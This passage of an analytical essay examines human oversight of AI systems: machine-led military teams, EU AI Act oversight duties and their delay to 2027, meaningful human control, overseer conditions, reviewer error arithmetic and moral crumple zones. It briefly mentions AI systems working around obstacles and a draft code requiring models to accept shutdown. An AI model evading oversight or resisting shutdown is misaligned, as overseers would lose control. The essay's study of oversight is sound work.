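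Sparrow and Henschke also count some current systems as minotaurs. American forces use automatic guns against incoming rockets and missiles, and Scharre treats a version that needs a person's authorisation as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the machine is in charge if that person is unlikely ever to contradict it. That goes a little too far, because a person who approves 1,000 correct firings and stops one at a friendly aircraft has done the job. A record of near-total agreement doesn't show whether someone would stop a mistaken firing, but testing them with a false target could.

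Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the moral objections that a machine can't respect soldiers as people with purposes of their own and can't take part in the exchange of reasons that makes power less arbitrary. But human generals also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, often without giving reasons, so Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to state an objection that applies only to machines. They still sense that putting people under machines treats the machines as more important. They weigh this against the prospect that minotaur teams, in which machines command people, will win battles and save their own side's soldiers, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

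### The commander who answers for it

Many officers would say that software can't command anyone, because command is a position only a person can hold. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, so the commander's decision is the commander's own. On this view, a soldier who follows instructions from his headset is obeying the officer who told him to use it, and that officer is responsible for the result.

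This is the delegation view of Luna's authority applied to the military, and it is convincing as an account of formal authority. Sparrow and Henschke mostly accept it. They expect the law to place responsibility on a human further up the chain of command, and they note that a squad under an AI leader looks like a minotaur by itself but like a centaur if the team includes the officer above it. But they think it still matters that the squad takes its directions from a machine.

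The reply does less to guarantee that commanders will exercise judgement. Hawkins himself observes that people with enough expertise to audit a system's output rarely work alongside it, and that faster operations leave commanders less time to understand it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but they need time and knowledge to do so.

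Accountability can push a commander to follow the system's recommendations. Suppose she disagrees with it in ten cases and is right in six of them. If she overrides it every time, she makes four wrong decisions, each on record as a recommendation she ignored. Following it every time leads to six wrong decisions, but she can point to the recommendation in each case. An army that investigates only overrides therefore gives her a reason to follow the system even though that leads to more errors. To avoid this, it would also have to ask officers who followed the system what they had checked, and hold them responsible for those checks.

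The law of command responsibility has a gap here too. It makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, and an officer who honestly relied on a bad recommendation may not have committed one either. A general could still be held responsible for the working conditions, such as how many targets each reviewer handles, whether reviewers can reject a target without having to defend the decision, and what happens to the system after a mistake. The inquiry into Minab is unpublished, so the public can't tell whether anyone has been held responsible for those conditions.

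Soldiers also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, which ought to be a last check on any commander, human or not. But an officer who has only a name on a list and 20 seconds to decide usually can't see what is wrong with an order as easily as someone told to shoot a prisoner.

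## What human oversight rules ask of the person in the loop

The European Union's AI Act covers civilian uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that a person can oversee them, and the organisations that use them must assign someone suitable to do it. That person is entitled to training, help with interpreting the system's output, and the authority to reject it. The Act doesn't apply to armies, so it doesn't give these entitlements to the officer with the list of names.

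### The overseer's powers on paper

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the main provision, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The table shows what the system's provider must make possible, and what that could mean for the manager of Ana's shop if the shop's rota program counted as high-risk.

| The overseer must be able to | In the shop, the manager would |
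| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that the program ignores unscheduled deliveries |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Keep reading the rota after 20 good weeks |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "five staff" is a forecast or a legal minimum |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Send Ana back to the stockroom |
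| Stop the system safely | Switch it off and reuse last week's rota |

These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so a shift-scheduling program might not need an emergency stop. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

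The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses an AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart doesn't show whether the person in charge of a system can tell a good output from a bad one.

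The overseer may decline any output, but Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't limit the burdens or penalties an employer can attach to declining. An employer could demand a written explanation for every override, for example. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to punish overseers for overriding, but the two articles contain no such ban. They also set no minimum time for each review, though an overseer who gets 20 seconds could argue that she lacks the "necessary support" Article 26 requires.

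### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Under the new timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit and the management of workers. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The content of the employer's duty hasn't changed, according to the updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

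The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that governments hadn't set up the bodies meant to check compliance. That is a fair argument, since a company can't easily prove that people can oversee its system "effectively" if nobody has said what counts as proof.

The new dates also affect which older systems are covered. A private employer's system that is in use before the duties start will be subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A chain that installs a rota program in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore never have to appoint an overseer under the Act. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their systems into line, whether or not the design changes. Most software gets regular updates, so courts may have to decide whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. Andon Labs' results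 with different models suggest that it should count as one.

The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge, which an employer could arguably do by offering a course that few people attend.

### Whose reasons the system follows

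The Act requires effective oversight without defining it. Philosophers had been working on a similar problem in the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted "meaningful human control". They added "meaningful" because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, involving a person doesn't guarantee the person is effective, particularly when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

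*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the most influential account, sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and would still respond correctly if the facts were different. The paper gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

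A rota program can fail in the same way. Suppose that from January to October there is too little work to fill a sixth day, so the program never gives anyone more than five working days in a row. Head office concludes that it respects people's need for rest. When work picks up in December, it gives Ana nine days in a row. The program never took account of the need for rest, and checking its rotas from the quiet months could not have shown this. Somebody would have had to test it on a busy month in advance.

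The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is too impaired to make decisions when the crash happens but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. On this account, responsibility for a mistake in a 20-second review may trace back to whoever approved such short reviews.

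Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons a system follows to be those of a designer, a legislator or a senior manager, not necessarily the operator's. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. So if head office understands the rota program and has set it to keep wages down, the program may be under meaningful human control even though neither Ana nor her manager can change anything.

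*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view, in which a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones that move the person in charge. This would help Ana, because her need for rest would count even if head office didn't care about it. But somebody would have to decide which reasons people ought to act on, and a dispute about Saturday shifts is mostly about that.

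The same paper warns that an AI agent can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to it and still fail to respond to more distant ones. Luna, which approved every request for time off even when that left the shop closed, seems to have had this problem. An overseer who checked each approval separately might have found nothing wrong.

### Four things an overseer needs

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. A more recent account, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focuses on the person doing the overseeing and is easier to apply to a particular job. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to do that.

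| Condition | What it means | What can undermine it | How the AI Act covers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | She can do something that makes a difference | A stop button that doesn't work, or a few seconds to press it | Powers to override and stop; "authority" |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and what to do | Time pressure, exhaustion, seeing the system's answer first | Duties about understanding and interpretation; "competence" and "training" |
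| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Dull work that makes her mind wander | Partly, through awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Conflicting duties, or having to justify overrides | Hardly at all |

The last row seems the most important in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both correct a hiring system's unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The nurse whose managers reportedly wanted patients' stays within 1 per cent of a forecast would have been in a similar position. She could have had the power to extend a stay, known that the patient needed it and been wide awake, and still not have extended it.

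Sterz and colleagues also suggest that making overseers accountable could have mixed effects. People who expect to have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But those who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can explain their objection well. An employer could keep most of the benefit by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the overseer agreed with the system.

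*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and on research into what makes jobs satisfying. It proposes making the work more motivating to improve people's intentions, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. A better screen probably wouldn't help the nurse much, because the nurse's problem was the target.

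Sterz and colleagues use their conditions to criticise Article 14 as a loose collection of items that legislators found useful. The requirement for a stop button is very specific, but "properly understand" could mean almost anything. The article requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input. A bank employee might know what a credit score of 43 means without knowing that the system has confused the applicant with somebody else.

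Their own account also has a gap, because they say an overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge and power without saying how much is sufficient. A court could adopt all four conditions and still not know whether three minutes per case is enough.

### One thousand outputs and a net gain of one

Whether oversight is sufficient depends partly on how often the overseer is right when she disagrees with the system. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. The overseer corrects 40 per cent of the mistakes, which is 20, but also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which is 19. Her review raises the number of correct outputs from 950 to 951.

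The table shows how this result changes in other circumstances.

| Situation | Mistakes she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original case | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| The system improves and makes only 30 mistakes | 12 | 19 | −7 |
| A warning makes her more suspicious of everything, so she catches 50 per cent of mistakes and overturns 4 per cent of correct outputs | 25 | 38 | −13 |
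| She checks only 200 outputs, which contain 40 of the 50 mistakes, and catches 60 per cent of those 40 | 24 | 3 | 21 |

In general, if she catches a share *c* of mistakes and spoils a share *f* of correct outputs, she reduces the total number of errors only if the system's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*). With the original figures, that is 0.02/0.42, about 4.8 per cent. If an employer buys a more accurate system and the reviewer's *c* and *f* stay the same, her review can therefore go from slightly useful to harmful.

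The third row is a problem for Article 14's provision on automation bias. Making people aware of a bias may lower their trust in good outputs as well as bad ones. Awareness helps only if they can also tell which outputs deserve less trust.

Counting mistakes can undervalue a reviewer, though. If a reviewer corrects 20 wrongful dismissals and delays 19 justified ones by a week, the corrections matter far more than the delays. So a reviewer who barely changes the total number of mistakes may still be worth paying when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other.

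The last row shows the benefit of what Sterz and colleagues call preselection. If each review in the original case took three minutes, all 1,000 took 50 hours. If she checks only 200 outputs in the same time, she can spend 15 minutes on each and would plausibly catch more. But the ten mistakes among the other 800 outputs will go through unseen.

### What experiments suggest about reviewers

Sterz and colleagues describe the experimental results on human oversight as mixed. People are especially likely to stop checking when a system is reliable, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. When nothing bad happens, the habit of not checking strengthens, and psychologists call the result "learned carelessness".

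Training can help if it shows people a system's mistakes before they meet them at work. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide also seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, although people then like the system less. An employer could go further and hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. In another approach, the system decides alone when it is confident, and otherwise shows the person a short list that very probably contains the right answer. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the list than when they had more options.

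*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. This fits the idea that people need both power and knowledge to be responsible. But the experiment was about how responsible people felt, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they would have caught.

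### Sharing control with the machine

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that the supervisor's role is part of why human oversight fails. A supervisor sets a goal, watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. With little else to do, she loses skill and becomes slower to notice trouble. When she then fails to step in, her employer may conclude that people are unreliable and automate more of the work, which leaves her with even less practice.

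They see this as worse for systems built on large general-purpose models, because such systems work too fast for anyone to follow and can do so many things that it is hard to list in advance what would count as abnormal. They propose that people and AI systems produce control together, as a team whose members adjust their roles as they go. This requires a shared understanding of the task, good communication, commitments that teammates can rely on, and habits that develop with practice.

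In Ana's shop, the program might tell the manager at nine that it has no information about deliveries. She replies that one is coming at eleven and Ana will unload it, and the program commits to giving Ana no instructions until noon. The manager stays in practice because she takes part in the planning every day.

The evidence for this approach is limited. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments on such teams, mostly run in laboratories and often as computer games. They acknowledge that research on teams has concentrated on performance and provides little guidance on legal or social risks. The friendly word "teammate" can also cover very different relationships. If Ana loses work hours for saying no to a program, it is still her boss, even if it talks with her all day and adjusts to what she tells it.

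### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is supposed to be checking. Agencies and their suppliers can then avoid accountability for any harm the algorithms cause, while the staff who operate them answer for it. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers have many cases to review and little time.

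Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process. This shifts the decision about whether to withdraw the system to people with the power to do so, which the human reviewer usually lacks.

Sterz and colleagues reply that dismissing human oversight altogether would be a mistake, since operators in some studies did find the system's errors. They would rather work out when oversight succeeds. Green's proposal would also let agencies keep human reviewers wherever they could show that the reviewers help, so the two sides differ mainly about who should have to prove this and what happens until they do. Green's rule seems better for a system that can cut off someone's benefits, but it may be too burdensome for one that sorts a council's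 mail.

The AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible and deployers to choose suitable people to carry it out, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to show that those people catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how regulators could check compliance.

One way to test a reviewer would be to slip known mistakes into the outputs she checks. If she catches 20 out of 50, her true catch rate is probably between about 27 and 54 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that she misses many mistakes. The tester would also have to count the correct outputs she overturned, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50.

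### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an overseer without real control a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the person nearest an automated system takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Two of her cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Tsamados and colleagues describe the operators in both as powerless, because they could not work out why their systems had failed or how to fix them.

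If Elish is right, rules like Article 26 could make things worse for overseers. Once an employer has assigned oversight to a named person with a training certificate, it can blame that person after an accident. If her training was a half-hour video and she had 400 outputs to approve that day, the certificate mainly protects her employer.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control, so it would be a mistake to blame an overseer who lacked any of these for what went wrong. An employer that gives an overseer too little time to understand the outputs can't then hold her responsible for approving them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may find it hard to enforce criminal liability against someone who lacked the relevant control.

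These are good arguments about what people deserve, but they don't prevent a manager from dismissing her. The Act helps her somewhat because its fines fall on the companies that provide or use the system. She could also use the legal standard in her defence, by asking her employer to show what training, authority and support it gave her. The logs might show how many outputs she had to review in a day, if the system records that number and the employer hasn't deleted the logs after six months.

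### Whether the rules protect the people a machine directs

Under Article 14, the power to override belongs to the overseer. In the shop, the overseer is the manager, so the article doesn't entitle Ana to stay where she is when the program sends her to the delivery bay.

Ana may not get even indirect protection. Annex III covers software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A program that gives the early shift to whoever sold the most the week before would probably count as high-risk. A program that uses only staff availability and expected sales might not, although she would find its instructions just as hard to refuse.

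If the program does count, Article 26 requires her employer to tell her and any workers' representatives about it before using it. The employer must also tell her if the program makes or helps to make decisions about her, but doesn't need her agreement. The oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That would cover nine days without rest, but perhaps not a pointless walk to the stockroom every 15 minutes.

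Some companies are also writing rules for the AI itself. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

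A rule like this would make the stop button more dependable, which matters more as systems become able to work around obstacles. It would not give the overseer more knowledge or reduce her workload. It also might not help Ana, because the human in control of a rota program may be somebody at head office. If she asked the program to leave her at the till but head office had told it to move her, a program that obeyed the people in charge would move her.

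An employer could make Ana one of the overseers. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange oversight, provided the people they choose have the necessary competence, training and authority. If Ana could override her own assignments after checking with whoever would cover for her, the program's output would be much closer to advice. This would work well for a nine-day run of shifts, since nobody is better placed than Ana to notice it, but less well for a shift that nobody wants, because each person could override it and leave it to the others.

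Even without that power, Ana can improve the manager's oversight by reporting problems. The rota shows the manager that someone is at the till at seven, but not that the first bus now arrives at half past. Suppose a rota for 400 shifts contains 20 mistakes like this, and the manager would find four of them by reading it. If staff can report problems without losing hours for it, and 15 of the 20 people affected do so, the manager can correct at least 15. If staff expect to be marked down as difficult, the manager may correct only the four she finds herself, even though her training, her authority and the button are the same.
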